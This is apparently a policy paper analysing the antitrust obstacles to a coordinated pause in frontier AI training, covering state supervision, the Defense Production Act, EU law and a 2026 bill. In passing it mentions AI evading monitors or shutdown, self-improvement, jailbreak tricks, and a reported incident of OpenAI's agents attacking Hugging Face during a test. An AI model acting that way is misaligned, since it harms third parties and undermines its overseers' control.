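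Cutting the developers' seats to a minority might not end their control of the board. The FTC's staff has warned that market participants can control a board through a veto, and if the restart needed every member's consent, a single developer could keep its rivals from training. It is also unclear whether an engineer who has left a developer but kept shares in it would count as an active market participant, because the Court never defined the term precisely.

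The better solution is to have the developers' engineers sit on an advisory panel and explain the evidence to an official, who makes the decision and is free to reject their advice. A court would examine what the official did. If the official merely signed whatever the panel recommended, the scheme would be little better than one that treats the official's silence as approval.

Even the strongest version leaves some uncertainty, because whether supervision counts as active depends on the facts of each case. The American Antitrust Institute calls this an unresolved policy problem for states. It also found no evidence in the case law that licensing boards would wrongly face ruinous damages after the dentists lost their case. This finding is only modestly reassuring for AI developers, who have far more customers than a licensing board has applicants and would be a more attractive target for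 lawsuits.

### Would approval count beyond the state's borders?

The Supreme Court upheld California's raisin programme even though between 90% and 95% of the state's raisins eventually went to other states or abroad. An AI pause would therefore not lose its immunity simply because customers in other states had to wait longer for a better model.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. California regulated raisins grown in the state, before packers shipped them. The five developers might make their decisions in California, but the computers they switch off might be in Texas or Virginia. The Court also noted that federal farm policy favoured such programmes, and a federal agency had lent money to support the raisin plan. The Trump administration has dismissed the AI companies' request as "moat-digging", so California could not claim similar federal support.

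Out-of-state effects also weaken the main justification for the doctrine. Supervision is supposed to let voters blame the officials who displaced competition, but a customer in Ohio cannot vote against California's governor. The Court upheld California's raisin program in *Parker* in 1943 even though raisin buyers in Ohio had no vote in California either. A judge who wanted to limit *Parker* could still reasonably start with this objection.

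#### Can a state regulate training that happens elsewhere?

The Constitution limits how far one state may regulate business in another, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. The leading recent decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The ban applied wherever the farm was, and nearly all the affected farms were outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the law and refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere, but it left room to strike down laws that directly control transactions with no connection to the state that passed them.

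Critics of state AI laws say this decision does not carry over to AI. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that farmers can afford new pens for the California market, but training one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else would be a billion-dollar undertaking. A Lawfare article similarly argues that farmers can set aside some pigs for California but developers cannot divide a training run that way, so one state's training rules would apply to the whole country.

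The factual point is correct, and it would count against a rule ordering every developer to stop, but it counts less against a voluntary pause. California would be allowing companies that wanted to stop to agree to do so, without ordering developers in other states to do anything. A company that disliked the terms could refuse to sign. A supervised agreement is therefore easier to defend on constitutional grounds than a state "kill switch", although it needs antitrust immunity and the kill switch does not.

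That advantage disappears if the statute pressures outsiders. If California fined developers that kept training while the five were paused, or barred their models from sale in the state, it would be regulating them directly. This would make the pause more effective but also strengthen the constitutional challenge.

#### Could other states still sue?

State-action immunity is an exemption from federal antitrust law, but most states also have their own antitrust laws. In *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that states may let people recover damages that they could not recover under federal antitrust law. California could exempt the pause from its own statute, but not from the statutes of other states, such as New York.

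Some states' antitrust laws follow federal exemptions, and many state courts interpret their statutes in line with federal decisions. California's approval might therefore help the five developers in several other states. They could not count on it everywhere, and an attorney general who opposed the pause would have good reason to challenge that protection in court.

California has a little under 12% of the US population. If the subscribers in the earlier illustration were spread evenly across the country, about 88% of their $60 million loss, or roughly $53 million, would fall outside California. Not every state would allow a claim, but a company's lawyers would have to check each state's law. Foreign competition law would be a further risk.

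States could reduce the problem by passing matching laws. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers in similar ways, so a joint scheme is conceivable. But each state would have to decide for itself to displace competition, and a common supervisor would need real authority from all of them. The threat of litigation would remain if even one large state stayed out.

### Could the federal government block the scheme?

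Congress can override a state's AI law, which would also remove any immunity that depends on that law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework, and none has passed since.

President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, but federal officials can sue or try to attach conditions to federal money. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law that was under way in October. A California pause law would be an obvious next target for an administration that opposes both state regulation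 and the companies' request.

The clearest threat to state supervision is a draft House bill that two members, one from each party, released in June 2026. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the exchange of cyber-threat information, through fiscal 2035. The bill would therefore keep some federal protection for sharing threat information while removing a state's ability to supervise a pause.

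A state statute that lets companies stop training runs would almost certainly be a law about AI development. If Congress banned such state laws on day 40 of the five developers' pause, the agency could lose its power to supervise the remaining 50 days. The developers would then have to resume training or continue the pause without a supervisor, and they might have only a few days to choose.

A milder form of federal involvement could cause a similar problem. Morrison Foerster explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards, which saves them from complying with the same rule twice. But if a pause law let federal approval replace the state's own review, no state official would be making the decision, and companies would probably lose their state-action immunity. The drafters would have to leave that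 option out.

### Do states have the experts, the data and the time?

California's SB 53 reports go to the office that coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes. New York chose its financial regulator, which has long experience with confidential company records but little with frontier models. Neither agency's usual work prepares its officials to judge whether a training run is likely to produce a model that can build its successor.

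California is better placed than most states to find people who can supervise a pause. According to Governor Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. But most of the relevant experts work for those companies, and the state would have to compete with their salaries. Verification bodies certified under SB 813 could supply much of the analysis, if someone at the agency understood it well enough to disagree with it.

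#### How would officials handle company secrets?

To approve the start and end of a pause, officials would need test results from unreleased models and information about each developer's training plans. These are among the most valuable secrets in the industry, and some would help an attacker.

Rival developers would learn less about one another's plans through a state agency than in direct talks. Each developer could send its data to the agency alone, and the agency could tell the others only that the trigger had been met and which runs had to stop. This would lower the risk that developers use the pause to coordinate prices or launches.

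Several states supervising a pause together might need the same records. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could give states a secure channel for confidential safety reports. This would solve the problem of sending the documents, but it would also increase the number of offices that could leak them.

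Secrecy makes it harder for the agency to publish written reasons. It could release a short public decision and keep the technical evidence under seal for a court. Customers and smaller rivals would then have to trust that the sealed evidence supported the decision, which would somewhat weaken the accountability that supervision is supposed to provide.

#### Could an agency decide quickly enough?

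Existing reporting deadlines are too long for a pause that has to start immediately. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A model could gain a capability that should trigger a pause soon after one assessment, and the pause might be due to end before the next.

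The agency could save time by reviewing the pause's trigger and scope months in advance. It would then only have to decide whether a particular test result met the trigger. An official with the evaluator's report and a precise definition of the trigger might do that in two or three days.

Advance approval alone would probably not be enough, because the Oregon doctors' case requires officials to review the particular decision. The agency should therefore issue a short written decision each time a finding starts a pause. If the agreement defines the trigger precisely, the agency will have less to decide. If it referred only to "dangerous capabilities", the evaluator and the companies would in effect choose whether to pause, and the official would have a few days to understand their choice.

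Developers would not have to keep training while they waited for the agency's decision. The one whose model failed the test could stop immediately, since it needs nobody's permission to act alone, and any of the others could stop for its own reasons. But until the agency decided, stopping under an agreement with one another would risk antitrust liability.

Setting up the system would take much longer than using it. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027, planned an order in early December to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. But agencies cannot write rules that displace competition until the legislature authorises them to do so. An ordinary bill that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective at once with a two-thirds vote in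 both houses, but the agency would still have to hire the people to run the system.

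## Can federal supervision provide the same protection?

Federal officials could supervise an AI pause as closely as any state agency, but the companies would have no immunity unless a federal statute provided it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the only existing statute that could plausibly cover a coordinated pause, and the President would have to start the process. The other federal tools are easier to use, but they mainly help companies that want to share information or do research together.

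### Why official encouragement is not enough

The *Parker* doctrine rests on the sovereignty of the states. A federal agency has no such sovereignty, because it has only the powers Congress gives it. Its officials therefore cannot suspend the Sherman Act by attending a meeting, which would override Congress. In a submission published as the OECD's *The Regulated Conduct Defence* (2011), the US government also distinguished state-action immunity from federal immunities and explained that regulation does not by itself exempt an industry from antitrust law.

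The leading case on official encouragement is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the early 1930s, American oil fields produced far more than the market could absorb, and small refiners with little storage sold their surplus petrol at whatever price they could get. A 1933 recovery law let industries write codes of conduct and exempted companies that followed an approved code from antitrust law. The federal officials who ran the oil code wanted prices to stabilise. The major oil companies arranged for each to buy the surplus of particular small refiners, whom they called "dancing partners". The Supreme Court struck down the recovery law in May 1935, but the companies kept buying into 1936. The government prosecuted them, and a jury convicted.

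The companies argued that federal officials had known about the buying programs and encouraged them. The Court answered that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had specified how to obtain immunity under the recovery law, and the companies had not followed that procedure. If informal approval were enough, the Court wrote, "virtual volunteers" would be deciding national policy. It added that even a proper approval would have expired with the law that authorised it.

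Federal testing of AI models is also voluntary. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Suppose federal testers find that a model can design its own successor. An official calls in five developers and urges them to stop training for 90 days, and they agree in the official's presence. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the official's support would almost certainly not protect them from an antitrust suit by their subscribers.

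Federal supervision might still reduce the risk of prosecution. The Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies over a meeting that the government had called, and executives might have a defence to criminal charges if a responsible official had told them the plan was legal. But private plaintiffs could still sue for treble damages.

This also limits what Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" could achieve without Congress. No federal official has a general power to waive the Sherman Act. The Attorney General can decline to sue, but cannot stop private parties, such as subscribers, from suing.

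### When do courts infer immunity from federal regulation?

Congress sometimes regulates an industry in detail without saying whether antitrust law still applies. Courts can then infer that it does not, a doctrine called implied immunity. Courts do this reluctantly, and only where the regulatory scheme and antitrust law are clearly incompatible.

The main modern example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Between 1997 and 2000, ten leading investment banks worked in groups to sell the first public shares of several hundred technology companies. Sixty investors later sued. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular shares only to buyers who accepted extra conditions, such as promising to buy more of them later at rising prices. The Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claim, and it relied on four considerations:

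1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had legal authority to supervise the conduct.
2. The SEC had used that authority.
3. Applying both bodies of law risked giving the banks conflicting instructions.
4. The conduct lay at the centre of the market that securities law regulates.

Three of these were easy to establish. The SEC could permit, limit or forbid almost everything the banks did when they sold new shares. It had written detailed rules on what they could tell investors and brought cases against banks that broke them. Joint selling was how new companies normally raised money from the public.

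The conflict was less obvious, because the investors were complaining about practices the SEC itself disapproved of. But the Court thought the line between forbidden and encouraged conduct was too fine for juries around the country to draw consistently. Banks would have avoided useful cooperation for fear that a jury might misread it. The investors also had less need of antitrust law, since the SEC enforced its rules and had to consider competition when making them, and investors could sue for damages under securities law.

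A voluntary AI framework would probably fail this test. The agency running it would have no authority to approve or reject an agreement among developers, and so no record of using that authority. The framework also would not conflict with the Sherman Act, because a developer can submit its model for review and obey the Act at the same time. The closer precedent is *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), in which the exchange had shut out a securities dealer. The SEC had no power to review how the exchange applied its rules in particular cases, and the Court refused to infer immunity.

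Binding rules would not necessarily change the result. The draft House bill that would suspend state laws on AI development would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors, and Mollenkamp reports penalties of up to $1 million a day. But each developer could meet these duties without speaking to a rival, so a lawsuit over a joint pause would not interfere with the duties. For the pause to be immune, the regulator would need power over the agreement itself. Immunity would also take away subscribers' antitrust claim without giving them another way to recover damages, such as the one the investors in *Credit Suisse* already had.

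Congress can rule out implied immunity by stating in a statute that antitrust law still applies, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. If it wanted a pause to be immune, it could write the exemption into the statute. Companies that rely on implied immunity may not find out whether they have it until years after they are sued.

### What does section 708 require?

Developers may not need a new statute for all joint safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Section 708 offers the most of both.

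Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" that helps provide for the national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust suits. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes these agreements as coordinating actions that might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law.

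The procedure has five main steps:

1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it. An official acting for the President must get the Attorney General's permission before consulting companies.
2. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that this official or a delegate chairs. The Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must attend or send someone. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, and somebody makes a verbatim transcript.
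3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. While the agreement is running, the companies keep minutes and other records and open them to officials. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor what the companies do and how it affects competition.
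5. The agreement expires after five years unless the official and the Attorney General repeat their findings.

Members of the public can submit comments and attend the drafting meetings, unless the official has grounds to close them. They can also read the transcripts and the agreement, except for classified and other protected material.

An agreement usually sets out only a general framework. The companies carry it out through "plans of action" for particular problems, and each plan needs the same approvals. For AI, the agreement might specify who tests models and how the government reviews the results, and a plan might contain the 90-day pause.

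#### What does the defence cover?

The defence applies in civil and criminal cases, including private suits for treble damages. It also covers state laws that resemble federal antitrust law, which is a large advantage over approval from a single state.

But it is an affirmative defence, so the company must plead it and prove that its conduct complied with the required procedure and the agreement's terms, and was within the agreement's scope. As with state approval, a private extension of the pause would have no protection. A plaintiff can also defeat the defence by proving that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

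The defence also requires that the President or the President's designee "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement or plan. Congress took this language from the state-action cases and applied it to federal officials. Courts have rarely had to interpret it in this setting, so a judge would probably start from the state cases, which require officials to review the particular restraint and have the power to reject it. If so, the companies could lose their defence if a federal official chaired the first meeting and then stopped supervising.

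### How FEMA used section 708 in the pandemic

In 2020, hospitals needed far more masks, gowns and ventilators than suppliers could deliver. Manufacturers and distributors could help by comparing stocks and deciding together who should supply which region, but when competitors do this, it can amount to dividing up the market. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 to let them coordinate.

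On 21 May 2020, FEMA held a public meeting to develop an agreement on manufacturing and distributing critical healthcare resources in a pandemic. The agreement took effect on 17 August and was to last five years. The detailed work required plans of action, so companies could not use the agreement as a general licence to cooperate. The first plan, which covered protective equipment, came in December.

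The agreement shows that the government can run the procedure under pressure, but it took 88 days to get from the first public meeting to the start of the agreement, almost as long as the pause in the AI example. Federal officials, like a state agency, would therefore have to approve an AI agreement and its trigger well in advance.

Staffing was also a difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), FEMA used the Act's powers in sometimes novel ways, including agreements with medical suppliers to coordinate information sharing. FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act during the pandemic. An agency supervising an AI pause would have to find people who understand both antitrust procedure and frontier models.

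The pandemic is also an imperfect precedent because the companies were trying to deliver more of what customers wanted. Other agreements under section 708 have had similar aims, such as making commercial ships available to the armed forces. An AI pause would withhold a product, so any harm to customers would be much easier to see.

### Could section 708 cover an AI pause?

Section 708 is in force because it is one of four provisions of the Defense Production Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and those powers lapsed in October and November 2025.

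Whether the Act covers a pause depends first on what counts as national defence. The Act's definition includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A pause on models that could disable a power grid would fit this definition fairly well. A pause on models that their developers could no longer control might also fit, if the government could explain how they threatened national security. A pause to protect jobs, or to give society time to adapt, would be much harder to justify.

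Nothing in section 708 limits it to agreements that increase production. A plaintiff would still argue that the Act as a whole is meant to get industry to make things, and that Congress never intended it to excuse companies for making less. The developers could reply that the text refers to helping to provide for the national defence, and that withholding a weapon from an enemy does this as surely as building one. No court appears to have decided the point. The developers' reading fits the text better, but a judge who disliked the pause could use the plaintiff's argument about the Act's purpose to rule against them.

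The DPA Modernization Act, a bill in Congress, would strengthen part of the case for federal supervision. It would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would help if the fear were that a model could design a pathogen. It would also create a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defence, but the subcommittee would not approve agreements about them. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for the bill in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

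Section 708 of the Act does not expire, but the section that defines national defence does. If that section lapsed during a pause, a plaintiff could dispute what the term meant. A court would probably keep using the familiar meaning, so this risk is smaller than the one the oil companies faced when Congress's whole exemption disappeared.

The Attorney General's finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose would be harder to obtain. The obvious alternatives are for each developer to stop when its own model fails, or for the five to share test results and decide separately. The government would have to explain why these were not enough, and the best explanation is the collective-action problem. The Attorney General might accept that explanation for a 90-day pause on one class of training runs, but an open-ended limit on the pace of progress would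 be harder to justify.

The main obstacle, however, is political. Companies can ask for a section 708 agreement, but only the executive branch can initiate one. The Trump administration, which has dismissed the developers' request for an exemption, would have to declare a threat, call the meetings and sign the approval. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under a different part of the Act that required reports from AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A future President who took another view could use section 708 to allow a supervised pause without a vote in Congress.

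Section 708 is the only existing federal route that combines a defence to private suits with compulsory supervision, so it deserves more attention than Felstead gave it in 2025. After discussing several ways to amend other statutes, Felstead mentioned it only as a subject for later research.

### What does the cybersecurity exemption protect?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is much simpler to use because companies need neither permission nor official supervision. Its antitrust exemption covers exchanging a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure", and helping to prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat.

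The exemption is broad, but only for the information it covers. The Act expressly does not permit competitors to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange information about "future competitive planning". A developer could warn rivals that hackers had found a way round a common safeguard, but could not use the warning to discuss when each would release a new model.

The Act covers some AI safety concerns better than others. A trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards might count as a way of defeating a security control, and an attempt to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, almost certainly would. Evidence that a model can help to make a biological weapon has no obvious connection with the security of a computer system. Distillation is a borderline case because the Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms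 of service.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing text already covers relevant research, but thinks Congress should add AI expressly. Felstead describes a 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute that would do so in a separate statute. The draft would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk", and the Institute also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. That would end private suits over covered exchanges while leaving the public some protection. But "assistance" is vague, and a developer might argue that agreeing to stop training assists everybody. The drafters would need to say whether they meant to allow such agreements.

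The 2015 Act may also not last. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The President signed the latest extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a stopgap funding law (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). It moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a longer renewal, Mollenkamp reports. If the Act expires, it will still protect exchanges companies have already made, but not new ones. Companies could then rely on a 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC, which was favourable to sharing cyber-threat information but does not bind private plaintiffs.

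### What do research ventures gain?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act leaves companies open to lawsuits but reduces their risk. It guarantees the rule of reason, including under similar state laws, and can limit damages to actual losses. To get the lower damages, the companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their written agreement. The notice names the participants and describes the venture's purpose, and the government publishes a summary. A company that wins can recover its legal fees in some cases, which should discourage weak claims.

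No official has to approve the venture. Five developers could agree to build a common test for dangerous capabilities, file their notice and start work. If subscribers later sued, the court would have to consider the developers' explanation of how the test improved their products.

The Act would not cover a promise to stop training if a model failed the test. It excludes output limits and, with narrow exceptions, agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause on training runs would. The developers would therefore have to keep the joint test separate from any agreement about what happened afterwards. A court might refuse to treat the two separately if they were really parts of one plan.

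Felstead's proposed amendment for safety pauses would require a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit. Developers would still have less protection than under section 708. They would get a full hearing and face lower damages, but they could still lose the case.

The Act protects a standards organisation while it develops a standard, but Congress did not extend this protection to the companies that take part in the organisation. An independent body could publish an AI safety standard under the Act's protection, but its members could still face treble damages if they had manipulated the standard, as the steel-tubing companies did.

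### How much is a letter from the Justice Department worth?

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a plan. The department can reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Developers may fear the third answer most. Felstead suggests this could explain why none of them seems to have asked, since a request could leave them more uncertain and draw attention to their plan.

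Even a favourable letter states only what the department intends on the day it is written. The department says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared by letter when the companies had disclosed everything. But the letter covers only the department's own cases, so it cannot bind the FTC, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff.

The Justice Department can issue business review letters quickly. In April 2020 it took only days to clear a plan by five medical distributors to work with FEMA on getting supplies to hospitals, months before the section 708 agreement took effect. But a letter can lose its value. In 2015 the department cleared a patent policy of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which sets technical standards. In 2020, under a different administration, it sent a second letter warning people not to read the first as an endorsement.

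A letter from the department may be enough for joint testing or threat sharing, because the legal risk is already low and a judge would give the department's view some weight. But requesting a letter for a pause could increase the legal risk. The companies would have to describe their agreement to limit output in detail, and the department normally publishes the request afterwards, so subscribers could quote it in a complaint.

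The existing tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Conduct covered | Prior approval | Continuing review | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Developing and carrying out an agreement for the national defence, possibly including a pause | Yes, from the responsible official and the Attorney General | Yes, by the responsible official, the Justice Department and the FTC | Complete defence if the company proves that it met the conditions |
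| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exchanging cyber-threat information and giving related help | None | None | No antitrust liability for covered exchanges |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and some production, but not a pause | None, though lower damages require notice | None | Suits remain possible, with the rule of reason guaranteed and single damages after notice |
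| Business review letter | Any plan that the Justice Department agrees to review | None, only a statement of the department's intentions | None, though the department can change its position | None |

These tools support Miller's view on threat sharing and joint testing. For a pause, developers would have to persuade the President to use section 708 or Congress to pass a new law.

### Why American immunity stops at the border

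None of these tools protects a developer from competition law in the European Union or the United Kingdom. In a similar case, *Wood Pulp* (1988), American pulp producers had formed an export association under a US statute that exempts such groups from American antitrust law. The EU's Court of Justice held that European law still applied to them when they sold in Europe. The American statute allowed them to coordinate but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both US and European law by competing.

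An AI pause under section 708 would be in the same position, because the agreement has to be voluntary. Developers would have a better argument if an American law required them to stop, since they could then say the two legal systems imposed contradictory obligations.

#### Could a pause qualify for an exemption in Europe?

Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty on how the Union functions prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

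1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that is not indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies assess for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if the European Commission or a plaintiff challenges them. Even a serious restriction can in principle be justified, which the American per se rule does not allow, but an agreement to limit output rarely qualifies.

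Hua and Belfield divide their fourteen forms of cooperation into long-term commitments, such as OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and nearer-term measures, such as exchanging information and setting standards. They recommend designing each form either to stay outside the prohibition or to meet the four conditions. They also warn that companies must comply with the separate rules on dominant firms and mergers, and that private claims can be larger than any fine. They cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which has since settled for £200 million.

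The second condition raises the same problem as the American cases, since many of the people a pause protects are not customers. The third would require the five developers to explain why the pause had to last 90 days and cover those particular training runs. The fourth would be difficult to meet if the five included every leading company, although they could point out that they were still competing to sell their existing models.

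#### What has changed since 2021?

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. The two companies and Daimler had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they had agreed not to compete on it. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' joint technical work itself. The case resembles the American smog suit of 1969, except that this time the companies admitted taking part. It is a warning to AI developers who might agree on a common safeguard and then stop looking for a better one.

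In 2023 the Commission issued new guidelines on cooperation among competitors, with a chapter on sustainability. Under the guidelines, an agreement's benefits to society as a whole can count under Article 101(3), but only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the product's consumers. This could help AI developers more than companies in most other industries, because so many people use AI. A new EU regulation that exempts joint research is less useful, because it applies to competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and it does not cover agreements to limit output or sales.

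British law has the same four conditions, but the Competition and Markets Authority has interpreted them more broadly for agreements to fight climate change. Its October 2023 guidance lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers, not only to those who buy the product. The authority also invited companies to discuss their plans and said it did not expect to fine those that did so and followed its advice. Taking the same approach to catastrophic risks from AI would remove one of the main objections to a pause. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so developers would have to ask the authority to extend it, and a private claimant could still sue them in the British courts.

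## What do the proposals of 2026 ask for, and how much supervision do they include?

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill before Congress, would let rival AI developers jointly pause training once they had sent the Justice Department a written notice. No official would have to approve the pause, reply to the notice or check what the companies did next. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105, and the matching House bill is H.R. 9914. Amodei's request for a waiver, about seven weeks later, was narrower as written. The Justice Department and the FTC are also considering new guidance on cooperation among competitors, but guidance cannot give anyone immunity.

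The bill contains two exemptions, one for sharing information about AI risks and one for agreements to delay or limit AI. Both would block private and government suits, and both would apply to most state antitrust law as well as federal law. The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. It adds that a state law counts as consistent unless it conflicts with them. The bill would therefore protect a pause much more widely than California could.

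### Which risks would the bill cover?

Both exemptions depend on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

1. Be stolen, distilled, developed or used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
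3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
4. Substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down the AI.
5. Improve itself, or help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five, or that serves one of the four countries.

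Under the list, developers could not use the exemption for a pause meant to give workers time to find new jobs or to let the public debate how fast AI should advance.

But it excludes few advanced models. It covers what AI has the potential to do, so nobody has to show that harm is near. The fourth item sets no minimum for the damage, so a model that could evade its monitors might count even if it had done nothing harmful. Claude Mythos would probably have met the second item because of its unusual hacking ability. Developers of the newest models could nearly always name a covered risk, so their protection would depend mainly on why they acted.

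### Sharing information and helping a rival

The first exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. It would extend the 2015 cybersecurity exemption to dangers that have little to do with computer security, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers or testing tools.

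A company that receives such help keeps the protection only if it uses the help for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. For instance, a developer might keep a rival's test results away from the staff who set prices and release dates.

The exemption for information sharing expressly does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents a similar list as a limit on the whole bill. In the bill itself, the list applies only to information sharing, and the exemption for delays has no such list.

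The drafters may have chosen not to apply the whole list to safety agreements because doing so might have cancelled the exemption. An agreement to delay a model limits output, and an agreement to sell a dangerous model only to approved customers could look like a boycott.

An agreement only on prices would still be illegal, because it does nothing to delay or limit AI. The omission matters more for agreements that limit AI and also divide a market. Suppose five developers agreed that only two of them would build models with advanced biological skills, so that fewer dangerous models would need guarding. They would have to prove that this was their real purpose, but no clause would rule the agreement out. The drafters could also have banned developers from exchanging price and cost information during a pause without weakening the pause.

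### Stopping together after a written notice

The second exemption lets companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This covers a coordinated pause, slower training, and restrictions on who may use a model. It also covers an agreement to do less testing, which could make sense if a test were dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one.

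The companies must first send a written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the proposed restriction.

The five developers in the earlier example could send the notice at noon and stop the specified training runs at one o'clock. They would not have to attach the evaluator's results or explain why they needed 90 days rather than 30. The bill has no waiting period, whereas companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days after notifying the government. It also sets no maximum length for a pause, requires no progress reports and includes no procedure for ending a pause. If the developers decided on day 80 to add another month, they would be wise to send a second notice because the scope would have changed, but they would still not need anyone's consent.

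Developers would have to notify the department before the delay but not before discussing it, so they could negotiate for weeks and send the notice at the end. If they dropped the idea, they would never send one, and it is unclear whether this exemption would cover their talks. The separate exemption for sharing information might, depending on what they had told each other.

The notice would also be secret, and the public could not obtain it under the freedom of information law. Joint research ventures and section 708 agreements get more publicity. The department could use the notice only in connection with an injunction, so not in a criminal case.

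Subscribers might never learn of an agreement to train a little more slowly, though they would see if five companies stopped releasing models. If they found out about the agreement and sued, they could probably get the notice from the companies, which would need it to prove their defence.

### What would the companies have to prove?

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so if subscribers sued over the pause, each developer would have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks. The definition of that phrase allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes.

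Commercial motives will be hard to separate from safety motives, because a developer that is behind gains time to catch up and one that is ahead avoids an expensive race. A single message welcoming the chance to finish another product could be enough for the case to go to trial. A company with motives as mixed as the steel-tubing maker's would probably lose its protection under this bill.

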